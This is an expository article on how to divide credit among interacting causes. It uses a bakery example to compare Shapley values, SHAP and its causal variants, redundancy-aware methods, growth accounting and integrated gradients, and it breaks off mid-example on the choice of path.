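# Assigning Credit Among Complementary Causes in Interpretability, Reinforcement Learning and Economics

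## Why credit is hard to divide when causes work together

Attribution means giving each of several causes a number for how much it contributed to an effect. Economists do this when they credit part of a country's growth to new machinery and part to better technology. Courts do it when they divide liability for a disease between two employers, and researchers who study neural networks do it when they work out which words of a prompt led to an answer. If every cause makes its own separate contribution, attribution only requires measuring each one. It is harder when causes work together, because part of the effect then comes from the combination, and more careful measurement doesn't reveal which cause should get credit for that part.

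A bakery with one oven and one baker is enough to show the difficulty. Its daily takings depend on which of the two it has:

| | No baker | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| No oven | 0 | 10 |
| Oven | 20 | 100 |

The oven alone brings in 20, because the owner rents it to neighbours. The baker alone brings in 10 from sandwiches. The *baseline*, which we compare the actual case against, has neither oven nor baker and brings in 0. The effect to divide is therefore the full 100 that the oven and baker bring in together.

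One way to measure the oven's contribution is to add only the oven to the empty building. Takings rise by 20, which is the oven's *solo effect*. The baker's solo effect is 10, so the two add up to 30 and leave 70 of the bakery's 100 unassigned. Another way is to remove the oven from the working bakery. Takings drop from 100 to 10, so the oven's *removal effect* is 90. Removing the baker instead drops them to 20, a removal effect of 80. The removal effects add up to 170, which is more than the bakery takes. Both calculations are correct, but the solo effects are useful to an owner who can afford only one purchase this year, while the oven's removal effect is useful to one who wants to know what a broken oven would cost.

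What separates the two measurements is the *interaction*: the joint effect minus the two solo effects, here 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. With $v$ for the takings,

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{oven}) - v(\text{baker}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{v(\text{both}) - v(\text{baker})}_{\text{oven's removal effect}} = \underbrace{v(\text{oven}) - v(\text{neither})}_{\text{oven's solo effect}} + I.$$

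So the oven's removal effect of 90 is its solo effect of 20 plus the interaction of 70, and the baker's 80 is 10 + 70. The solo effects leave out the interaction, so they sum to 100 − 70 = 30, while the removal effects count it twice and sum to 100 + 70 = 170. Causes with a positive interaction, like this oven and this baker, are *complements*, which means they achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone.

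Many people want the credits to add up to the whole effect, a requirement called *completeness*. Game theorists call it efficiency, and *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) calls it full attribution. One way to meet it is to add the causes in a fixed order and credit each with the increase it brings. If the oven comes first, it gets 20 and the baker gets 80. If the baker comes first, the baker gets 10 and the oven gets 90. Both lists add up to 100, but each gives the entire extra 70 that the two produce together to whichever came second. The paper, which aims to divide an investment fund's results among the decisions behind them, identifies the central difficulty as the fact that what a cause adds depends on which others are already in place.

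### When causes can replace each other

Now give the bakery a permanent baker and two ovens, with only enough customers to keep one oven busy:

| | No second oven | Second oven |
|---|---|---|
| No first oven | 0 | 100 |
| First oven | 100 | 100 |

Each oven has a solo effect of 100 and a removal effect of 0. The interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. The ovens are *substitutes* because each can replace the other, so their combined effect is less than the sum of their solo effects. Someone who tested them by removing one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the bakery would earn nothing if both were removed.

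The two-oven table is a logical OR. A pure AND would have the values 0, 0, 0 and 100, and the first bakery is a softened AND, since oven and baker each earn a little alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through both cases for parts of a neural network. If a part C responds only when A and B are both active, switching off either one has a visible effect, and switching on just one has none. If C responds to A or B, the results reverse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions simply sum, and they sort connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, into all three types. (Their "completeness" is a different thing from the one above: whether a list of a network's important parts leaves any out.)

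Researchers commonly read a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, object that one signed number can mix several mechanisms. A medical example from Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, illustrates the problem. Patients with a certain chronic nerve inflammation benefit from infusions of immunoglobulin and from plasmapheresis, which filters the blood. The treatments do less when given together, because the filtering removes the immunoglobulin. The interaction is negative even though the treatments are not redundant.

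### The bakery's pattern in real data

Smoking and asbestos combine much like the oven and the baker. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer risks from an older study: 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. The solo effects are 0.83 and 0.55 percentage points, and the interaction is 3.01 points, more than the two solo effects combined. If the figures reflect causal effects, removing smoking would prevent 85% of the cancers among workers with both exposures and removing asbestos would prevent 79%, for a total of 164%.

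The excess comes from counting the same outcome more than once. Rothman and Greenland (2005) give this explanation for a similar case in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, where a cancer that needed two exposures is counted under each. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this objection fallacious because it assumes that every cancer has a single cause. Since a cancer can have several causes, the percentages can add up to any amount.

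An interaction computed from risks is also an average over people, so it can combine different kinds of cases. Some of the cancers among doubly exposed workers needed both exposures (AND), while others would have followed from either one (OR). If neither exposure ever protects anyone, the interaction equals the AND cases minus the OR cases, but the four risks don't determine the two numbers separately. The bounds that Luo and colleagues state put the AND cases between 67% and 79% of the cancers in this group, and the OR cases between 0% and 12%.

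Opposite interactions in different people can cancel out completely across a group. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine a group of two people, one who falls ill from either exposure and one who falls ill only from both. Each exposure alone produces one case and the two together produce two, so the interaction for the group is zero, even though the effect of one exposure on each person depends on the other exposure.

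### The easy case

Suppose the owner has a bread stall that brings in 20 and a newspaper stand in another town that brings in 10. Together they bring in 30, so the effect is *additive* and the interaction is zero. Each business's solo effect equals its removal effect, the order of adding them makes no difference, and the credits sum to the total without adjustment. Every method in use credits the bread stall with 20 and the newspaper stand with 10, provided it starts from the same baseline.

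Some real cases come close to this. In an investment example that Moehle and colleagues take from a textbook, a benchmark portfolio returns 6.4%. Changing only the mix of countries would have given 5.2%, and changing only the choice of stocks would have given 9.4%. The fund did both and returned 8.3%. The solo effects are −1.2 and 3.0 percentage points, and the removal effects are −1.1 and 3.1. The interaction is only 0.1 points, so the choice of method hardly matters here, whereas in the bakery example it determines how most of the credit is divided.

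### When one cause brings about another

So far the table has described how the oven and baker produce takings, but not how they came to be there. Suppose no baker would work in a building without an oven, but a baker arrives as soon as the owner buys one. The baker is then an *induced cause*, a cause that another cause in the account has partly produced. Medical researchers call it a mediator. The table of takings and the interaction of 70 haven't changed, but buying the oven now raises takings from 0 to 100.

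The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition separates the two kinds of dependence. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas, which require only the table and two more facts: whether there is a baker without the oven ($M_0$, 0 or 1) and whether there is one with it ($M_1$, 0 or 1).

| Part of the oven's effect | Formula | Baker there anyway | Baker comes with the oven |
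|---|---|---|---|
| Neither interaction nor mediation | oven's solo effect | 20 | 20 |
| Interaction only | $I \times M_0$ | 70 | 0 |
| Interaction and mediation | $I \times (M_1 - M_0)$ | 0 | 70 |
| Mediation only | baker's solo effect $\times (M_1 - M_0)$ | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 90 | 100 |

If the baker would be there with or without the oven, the oven's total effect is just its removal effect. If the oven causes the baker to be there, its total effect includes everything the baker adds. The interaction between them doesn't settle whether the baker should still get separate credit in that case.

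Either kind of dependence can occur without the other. Luo and colleagues assume that smoking and asbestos exposure don't affect each other, but the two still interact strongly. If the bread stall's profits had paid for the newspaper stand, the stand would be an induced cause, but the two businesses would not interact.

One cause can also act through another and interact with it. Hilkens and colleagues study a trial in which aerobic exercise improved movement in people with Parkinson's disease. Exercise makes people fitter, which may improve movement, but exercise may also help more in those whose fitness rises most. The traditional calculation, which assumes that exercise and fitness don't interact, attributed 31% of the benefit to fitness.

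### Where the problem arises

Economists meet both kinds of dependence in growth accounting, which credits part of a country's growth to the growth of measured inputs such as capital and labour and interprets the remainder, total factor productivity, largely as technology. The growth to be divided can be large. Hulten's *Total Factor Productivity* puts American output per head at about $765 on the eve of the Revolution and $26,847 in 1997, both in 1992 dollars. New technology makes machines more productive, which is an interaction, and also leads firms to buy more of them, which makes capital an induced cause. Hulten describes how the method developed from a simple split between capital and productivity into an account in which the two interact and the growth process itself partly produces both.

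In reinforcement learning, a program (the *agent*) tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. A chess program may receive its only reward after forty moves, and a team of robots may receive a single shared reward, so the designer needs a rule for deciding which moves or robots to reinforce.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's output by dividing credit for it among *input features*, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, or among the network's internal *components*, such as single neurons or whole layers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, find that both kinds of work use much the same techniques. They also warn that altering one feature at a time misses what several features do together.

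People in these fields have taken six positions on what to do with the bakery's 70. One is to split it by rules of fairness, which leads to the Shapley value, the average of what a cause adds over all the orders in which the causes could arrive. Another is to use path methods, which raise all the causes from the baseline in many small steps and credit each with the change its own steps produce; growth accounting is closely related. Researchers who ablate networks, disabling a part to see what changes, report removal effects and give up completeness. Others list the interaction separately and credit no single cause with it. Many in reinforcement learning ask only that the credit help agents learn. Some scientists and philosophers hold that a percentage for each cause has no meaning when an effect needs both.

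## Splitting the joint effect by rules of fairness

Someone who wants the credits to add up, and has no reason to put either the oven or the baker first, can average each one's contribution over both orders. The oven brings in 20 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so its average is (20 + 90)/2 = 55. The baker's average is (10 + 80)/2 = 45, and the credits add up to 100. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate, and it is now called the *Shapley value*. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

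For any number of causes, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ causes, $S$ is a group of causes that doesn't include cause $i$, and $v(S)$ is the effect when only the causes in $S$ are switched on. The bracket is what $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The causes before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With two causes, both fractions are 1/2. With three, a cause's solo effect and its removal effect each have a weight of 1/3, and what it adds to each other cause alone has a weight of 1/6.

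### Why the axioms leave one answer

Averaging over orders may look like a mere compromise. Shapley's argument for it was that it is the only rule that satisfies four requirements, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: the credits add up to the whole effect.
- *Symmetry*: two causes get equal credit if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
- *Null player*: a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
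- *Additivity*: if an effect is the sum of two others, such as bread takings and cake takings, a cause's credit for the sum is the sum of its two credits.

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2025) sketches the proof. Any table of effects can be broken into pieces, each of which adds a fixed amount once a particular group of causes is complete and nothing before that. The bakery has three pieces: 20 once there is an oven, 10 once there is a baker and 70 once there are both. The axioms allow only one way to split each piece. Causes outside the group are null players and get nothing, while those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness they share the amount equally. The oven and the baker therefore get 35 each from the piece worth 70. By additivity, each cause's credit is the sum of its shares, so the oven gets 20 + 35 = 55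 and the baker gets 10 + 35 = 45.

The amount that a group $S$ pays beyond what its smaller subgroups already pay is its *Harsanyi dividend*, $\Delta(S)$. For two causes it is just the interaction. The Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|},$$

so every interaction is split equally among the causes in it, however unequal they are otherwise. This also works for substitutes. The two ovens have dividends of 100, 100 and −100, and each gets 100 − 50 = 50.

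Without the symmetry axiom, the orders can be weighted in any way, and the oven's credit can be anything from 20 to 90. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) discusses this family of rules, called the Weber set, and other rules that also keep completeness. One of these others, the proportional value, does not satisfy additivity. For two causes, it divides the total in proportion to their solo effects, so the oven would get 66.7 and the baker 33.3. An owner could consider this split fairer than 55 and 45 without making a mathematical mistake.

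### Turning a prediction into a game

To apply the formula to a model, researchers treat its input features as the players and its prediction as the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Suppose a neural network estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year from twelve features such as age, education and marital status. The baseline is the network's average output over the data. For each set of features $S$, $v(S)$ is the network's expected output given only those facts about the person. The features' credits add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the baseline.

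Lundberg and Lee also avoid additivity, which can seem more like a convenience than a principle of fairness. They replace it with *consistency*, building on a 1985 theorem by Young. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, consistency requires that the feature's credit not fall. Together with completeness and a condition on missing features, consistency again leaves only the Shapley value.

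A network built for twelve inputs can't run on three, however, so computing $v(S)$ means filling in the absent features somehow. One option is to average over the data as observed, using only cases that match the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The other is to set the known features by intervention and draw the rest from the whole data set, whether or not they fit:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

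where $\bar S$ stands for the absent features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first formula but often compute the second, as an approximation that assumes the features are independent.

The choice can decide whether a feature gets any credit at all. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model that outputs its first feature and ignores the second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the calculation goes as follows:

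| | Data as observed | Set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| $v$(neither) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$(first feature) | 1 | 1 |
| $v$(second feature) | 1 | 0.5 |
| $v$(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to the first | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit to the second | 0.25 | 0 |

On the observed data, knowing the second feature reveals the first, so the second gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the table $v$, where the second feature makes a difference, and not to the model $f$. Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervention is the right choice, because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, and one input can be changed while the others stay fixed. On this view, SHAP's approximation was better than its definition, and estimating the definition more accurately would make the explanations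 worse.

The main objection to intervention is that it feeds the model impossible cases. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that in census data it can combine "never married" with "husband". The model never learned from such people, so its outputs for them may mean little. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that intervention takes the model outside its data, while conditioning requires a second model of how the features are related. It also reports that some researchers find it paradoxical to credit an unused feature, while others welcome this because they want to measure the information a feature carries.

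Conditioning also has the awkward consequence that credit depends on which columns happen to be in the data, as Sivill and Flach (2023) point out in *Shapley Sets*. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), each feature gets a credit of 0.5. If we add a column that duplicates the second feature and that the model ignores, the second feature's credit drops to 0.25, even though the model hasn't changed.

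Even a feature the model uses can get a strange amount of credit. Il Idrissi and colleagues give formulas for the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with correlated standard normal features. If the correlation is 0.5 and the input is (2, 0), conditioning gives the first feature 3.25 and the second −1.75. The second feature is at its average, but someone who knows only that the first is 2 would expect the second to be 1 and the output to be 5. Learning that the second is 0 lowers the expected output to 2, and most of the negative credit comes from that drop. They also argue more generally that the axioms govern how the values in the table are combined, not how the table is made. Uniqueness is therefore a weaker defence of SHAP than it sounds, since two people can accept all four axioms and still disagree about whether a feature matters.

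### The case for the method

Once a table is fixed, the axioms do protect against arbitrary choices. The Shapley value divides the whole effect exactly once and gives every order of adding the causes equal weight. Moehle and colleagues support it with two extreme cases. If two causes are useless alone but valuable together, or if they are exact duplicates, intuition suggests that they should share the credit equally, and the Shapley value splits it that way. The method needs only the effect of each combination of causes, so it works for any function, including one that has jumps or whose inner workings are unknown.

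When the causes are players who could leave the group, the Shapley value can also give them a reason to stay. If each cause adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, every group gets at least what it could earn by itself, as Czarnecki and colleagues note. Here the oven gets 55 and the baker gets 45, while alone they could earn only 20 and 10.

Substitutes can break this guarantee. In one of Shapley's examples, traders own single gloves and a pair sells for $1. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and each of the others about 17. The left-glove owner and either right-glove owner could make the full dollar without the third trader, yet together they get only about 83 cents. Shapley thinks it reasonable for the value to give some credit for the bargaining power of the more numerous side, since right-glove owners could collude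 to raise their price. The pixels or words fed to a neural network can't collude, so there the method has to be justified by the axioms themselves.

### Credit and the effect of a change

Sivill and Flach object that equal splitting can mislead someone who wants to change the output. Their example is $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and have mean zero. Of the output of 3, $X_1$ produces 1 by itself, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ split the 2 they produce together, so each feature gets a credit of 1. But resetting $X_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, whereas resetting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ lowers it by 2.

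The equal split can still be defended as an explanation of how the 3 came about, which is a different question, and Sivill and Flach accept that it makes sense in those terms. Their own method, Shapley Sets, doesn't divide credit between features that interact. It checks whether the joint effect of two sets of features equals the sum of their separate effects, and merges the sets if it doesn't. Here it credits $X_1$ with 1 and the pair $X_2, X_3$ with 2. The search takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $n \log n$, far fewer than the full formula needs. However, the method doesn't assign credit to the individual members of a group. It would credit "oven and baker" with 100, the total the bakery's owner started with, and if every feature of a model interacted with some other, the whole input could end up as one group. Interaction indices avoid this by reporting the 70 separately.

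### When one feature causes another

Symmetry also takes no account of which causes brought about others. Frye and colleagues argue that if one feature fully determines another, we might want to give the first all the credit, even if the two are equally informative. They keep the other three axioms and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the census data, they put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex, which had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, then got the largest credit, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and hours worked.

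The reverse order is useful for detecting discrimination. A university may accept that women and men apply to different departments, and that some departments are harder to get into. If department comes first and sex second, any credit sex receives reflects an influence that the choice of department doesn't explain.

Other researchers keep all the orders and change the table. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets features by intervention, so that changing a feature also changes whatever it affects, and separates each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect part. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) use the same formula, which they call *do-Shapley*, and extend it to outcomes that no available model computes, such as whether a streaming service's customers stay. Since nobody can rerun those customers' decisions, the values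 have to come from past records and a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Jung and colleagues prove that this is possible if, roughly, no hidden common cause links a variable to anything it directly affects.

The bakery shows how far these versions can differ. Suppose again that a baker arrives as soon as there is an oven and never works without one. Suppose also that nearly all the buildings in town are empty, so that average takings are close to 0. For a building with both, the credits are approximately:

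| Version | $v$(oven) | $v$(baker) | Oven's credit | Baker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the model's inputs | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Data as observed | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Do-Shapley | 100 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| Asymmetric, oven first | 100 | not used | 100 | 0 |

All four versions add up to 100 and give the oven and baker the same combined share. They differ because the first treats the baker as independent of the oven, the second treats each as evidence of the other, and the last two account for the fact that the baker comes because of the oven.

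Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both causal versions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. Do-Shapley requires the takings of a baker without an oven, which would never occur in this town. The asymmetric version never adds the oven after the baker. This is harmless here, but if an oven only slightly raised the chance of getting a baker, the oven would get little more than its solo effect of 20 and the baker would get nearly all of the 70. Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. The arrow from oven to takings can then be added before or after the arrow from baker to takings, so the oven can get some of the credit for the interaction. They show that, of the methods they compare, only DAG-SHAP meets all four of their requirements, though they chose two of these to capture exactly what they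 found missing in the other methods.

All these versions need causal knowledge that the data may not supply. Frye and colleagues' method can work with a partial ordering, such as age coming before education, while DAG-SHAP assumes a full causal graph.

### Redundant features

Equal splitting creates a different problem when features carry overlapping information. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider how to divide the output variance of a model that adds two independent features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and ignores a third that is correlated with $X_1$. With a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley value gives $X_1$ 34%, $X_2$ 50% and the ignored feature 16%. *Proportional marginal effects*, which Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives 50%, 50% and 0%. This method adapts the proportional value so that, with two causes, credit is proportional to removal effects instead of solo effects. The ignored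 feature gets no credit because removing it does not reduce the variance explained. The method satisfies completeness but not additivity.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each feature by its smallest contribution over all orders, instead of its average contribution. In the paper's example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. The Shapley values, measured by how much each feature improves prediction, are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing, so their minimums are 0. The minimum for $X_3$ is 1, so only $X_3$ is worth keeping. The minimums don't add up to the whole effect, because the method is meant to select features, not divide credit.

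MinShap relies on a condition called *null monotonicity*: a feature that adds nothing to some group must also add nothing to any larger group. Its authors suggest that the method could also be used on parts of neural networks, such as attention heads and circuits. Complements could cause trouble there, because the condition fails in a pure AND, where each cause adds nothing alone and the whole effect once the other is present. MinShap would label both causes redundant. It also has a problem with exact substitutes. Each of the two ovens has a minimum contribution of 0, the same misleading result as removing them one at a time.

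A third approach is for users who want a short list, such as the three most important regions of an image. Czarnecki and colleagues give the example of three players who together produce two units and two others who together produce one. The Shapley values are 0.67 for each player in the first group and 0.5 for each in the second, so a list of the top three would leave out the second group. Their *indivisible Shapley value* picks one player at a time and subtracts what that player's group has already received, so the list includes two players from the first group and one from the second.

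### The cost of computing it

The full formula needs the effect of every combination of causes, and $n$ causes have $2^n$ combinations. Moehle and colleagues give the count as about 1,000 for ten features and a billion for thirty. A 200-word prompt would have more than $10^{60}$. Conditioning on the observed data adds work, since each combination also needs its own estimate of how the absent features are distributed.

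In practice, the simplest way to approximate Shapley values is to average over a random sample of orders, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples combinations of features and fits one number per feature, so that the sum for each combination comes as close as possible to the model's output. They prove that with the right weights, fitting all the combinations would give exactly the Shapley values. Those weights are largest for combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a combination of one feature counts 70 times as much as a combination of five.

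Knowing the type of model can reduce the computation further. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's credit is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, so there is no need to try combinations of features. Deep SHAP, for neural networks, computes Shapley values for small components and passes them back from the output to the inputs. It is fast because it treats the network's non-linear parts as linear when it combines them, so it is least reliable where features interact strongly.

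## Adding up small contributions along a path

The Shapley value compares cases in which each cause is either fully on or fully off. But many causes vary by degree, such as the amount of machinery in a country or the brightness of a pixel. *Path methods* use the values in between. At each small step from the baseline, a cause gets credit equal to its marginal effect (how much the output changes per unit of that cause) times its change in that step.

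Small steps help because they leave almost no interaction to divide. Suppose an output is the product of two causes, $f = xy$, and both rise from 0 to 1. In a single step, neither cause adds anything alone, so the whole effect of 1 is interaction. In ten equal steps, the solo effects within the steps add up to 0.9 and the interactions to 0.1. In a thousand steps, the interactions add up to only 0.001. In the limit, the credits sum to the whole effect, with no remainder to divide. The two causes are still complements, but their interaction now appears in the marginal effects, because each unit of $x$ adds more as $y$ grows, and vice versa.

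Suppose the bakery's owner can rent the oven for any fraction $a$ of the day and hire the baker for any fraction $b$, and takings are $20a + 10b + 70ab$. If both fractions rise together from 0 to 1, adding up the small contributions along the path credits the oven with $20 + 35 = 55$ and the baker with $10 + 35 = 45$. These are also their Shapley values. The two methods disagree when the interaction term is not symmetric in $a$ and $b$.

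### The growth equation

Economists have divided growth in small steps since the 1950s. In 1957 Robert Solow started from a production function,

$$Q = A\,F(K, L),$$

where $Q$ is a country's output, $K$ its capital (machines, buildings and so on) and $L$ its labour. The factor $A$ is productivity, which determines how much output the country gets from given amounts of the other two. If all three change slightly, output changes by

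$$dQ = F\,dA + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial K}\,dK + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial L}\,dL.$$

Dividing by $Q$ turns the changes into growth rates:

$$\frac{dQ}{Q} = \frac{dA}{A} + \left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial K}\cdot\frac{K}{Q}\right)\frac{dK}{K} + \left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial L}\cdot\frac{L}{Q}\right)\frac{dL}{L}.$$

Each bracket is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%.

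Nobody can directly observe the marginal product of a country's whole workforce. Solow's solution was to use prices. A competitive firm keeps hiring until one more hour of work adds output worth just the wage, so the wage reveals labour's marginal product. With $w$ for the wage and $p$ for the price of output, $\partial Q/\partial L = w/p$, and labour's elasticity becomes $wL/pQ$. That is the share of national income that goes to labour, which statisticians can look up. The same argument works for capital and its rental price. The equation then reads:

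$$\text{output growth} = \text{productivity growth} + s_K \times \text{capital growth} + s_L \times \text{labour growth},$$

where $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the income shares of capital and labour.

Everything here except productivity growth can come from national statistics, so economists calculate productivity growth by subtraction. This is why total factor productivity is also called the residual. For American private business between 1948 and 1996, Hulten gives yearly growth of 3.4% in output, 3.7% in capital services and 1.4% in labour input. If capital's share is about a third, capital accounts for 1.23 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.93, which leaves 1.2 for productivity.

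The method is convenient because it uses prices instead of requiring knowledge of the form of the function $F$, but the prices have to be competitive. Hulten notes that where firms can charge more than their marginal cost, income shares no longer match elasticities and the residual is biased.

A growth account always adds up because productivity is credited with whatever is left over, called the residual. This is weaker than completeness in the Shapley value, where each credit is calculated separately. Any input that statisticians miss ends up in the residual. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, recalls finding in the 1950s that the residual made up about 90% of the growth in American output per head since the Civil War. It included education, research, economies of scale and workers' moves to more productive jobs as well as technology, and he called it "some sort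 of measure of ignorance". Edward Denison later estimated several of these items separately, which reduced the residual from 83% to 44% for growth in output per hour of work between 1929 and 1982.

### When marginal products use up the output

The level of output also has an adding-up condition. It holds if, when every employer pays each input its marginal product, the payments add up to exactly what the economy produces.

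They do under *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output. In symbols, $F(\lambda K, \lambda L) = \lambda F(K, L)$ for any $\lambda$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and then setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$K\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial K} + L\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial L} = F(K, L).$$

The left side is what capital and labour receive, and the right side is what they produce. This is a case of Euler's theorem. If multiplying the inputs by $\lambda$ multiplies output by $\lambda^h$ instead, the payments come to $h$ times the output. With increasing returns ($h > 1$) there isn't enough output to pay everyone, and with decreasing returns some is left over.

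The function $x y^2$ has $h = 3$. At the point (1, 1) its output is 1, but the marginal product of $x$ is 1 and that of $y$ is 2, so the payments would come to 3. The problem is the same as with removal effects in the bakery. Every unit gets the price of the last unit, which benefits from all the others.

*Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009) shows that the residual in the growth equation measures the growth of $A$ even without constant returns, provided economists independently know the value of capital's marginal product. Usually they don't, so they give capital all the income that remains after wages, which assumes constant returns.

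### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied the same idea to neural networks. The marginal effects of a network's input features make up its *gradient*, which software can compute for all features at once. A simpler method, which multiplies the gradient at the actual input by each feature's change from the baseline, can fail badly. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

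*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over the whole journey. For a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the credit of feature $i$ is

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying that by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives $x$ its full credit of 1. With several features, the credits add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

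For an image, the baseline might be a black picture whose pixels all brighten together until they reach their real values. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. To estimate Shapley values for a 100-by-100-pixel picture, adding the pixels in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, many of them on patchworks of real and black pixels that may be unlike anything in its training data. Integrated gradients avoids these patchworks, but its intermediate inputs can be strange too. In a text model, the line from a zero vector to a word's vector passes through points that don't represent any word.

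The credits depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks with different wiring get the same credits if their outputs match on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this isn't true of two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Those methods use finite differences in place of gradients and multiply them layer by layer. The chain rule, which makes that multiplication valid for gradients, doesn't hold for finite differences in general.

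The formula dates back to 1974, when the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a way to extend the Shapley value to a continuum of players. Economists use their method to share costs. Suppose several towns build a common water system whose cost depends on how much water each one wants. The *Aumann–Shapley* rule scales up all the towns' demands together from zero and charges each town the marginal cost of each bit of its demand as it is added. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

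Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, show how the ordinary Shapley value turns into this rule. They consider what would have to change for a model to give a different answer, such as accepting a loan applicant it now rejects. They cut each feature's change into small steps, treat every step as a separate player, calculate the steps' Shapley values and add them up by feature. With one step per feature, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. If the function is smooth, the credits approach those of the straight path as the steps get finer, because when thousands of tiny steps occur in random order, all the features tend to advance at about the same rate.

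### The choice of path

A box with a square base of side $y$ and height $x$ has volume $f = x y^2$. If both $x$ and $y$ grow from 0 to 1, how much of the final volume is due to the height and how much to the side of the base?

On the straight path, $x$ and $y$ both equal $t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The marginal effect of $x$ is $y^2$ and that of $y$ is $2xy$, so the credits are

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13 \quad\text{for } x, \qquad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23 \quad\text{for } y.$$

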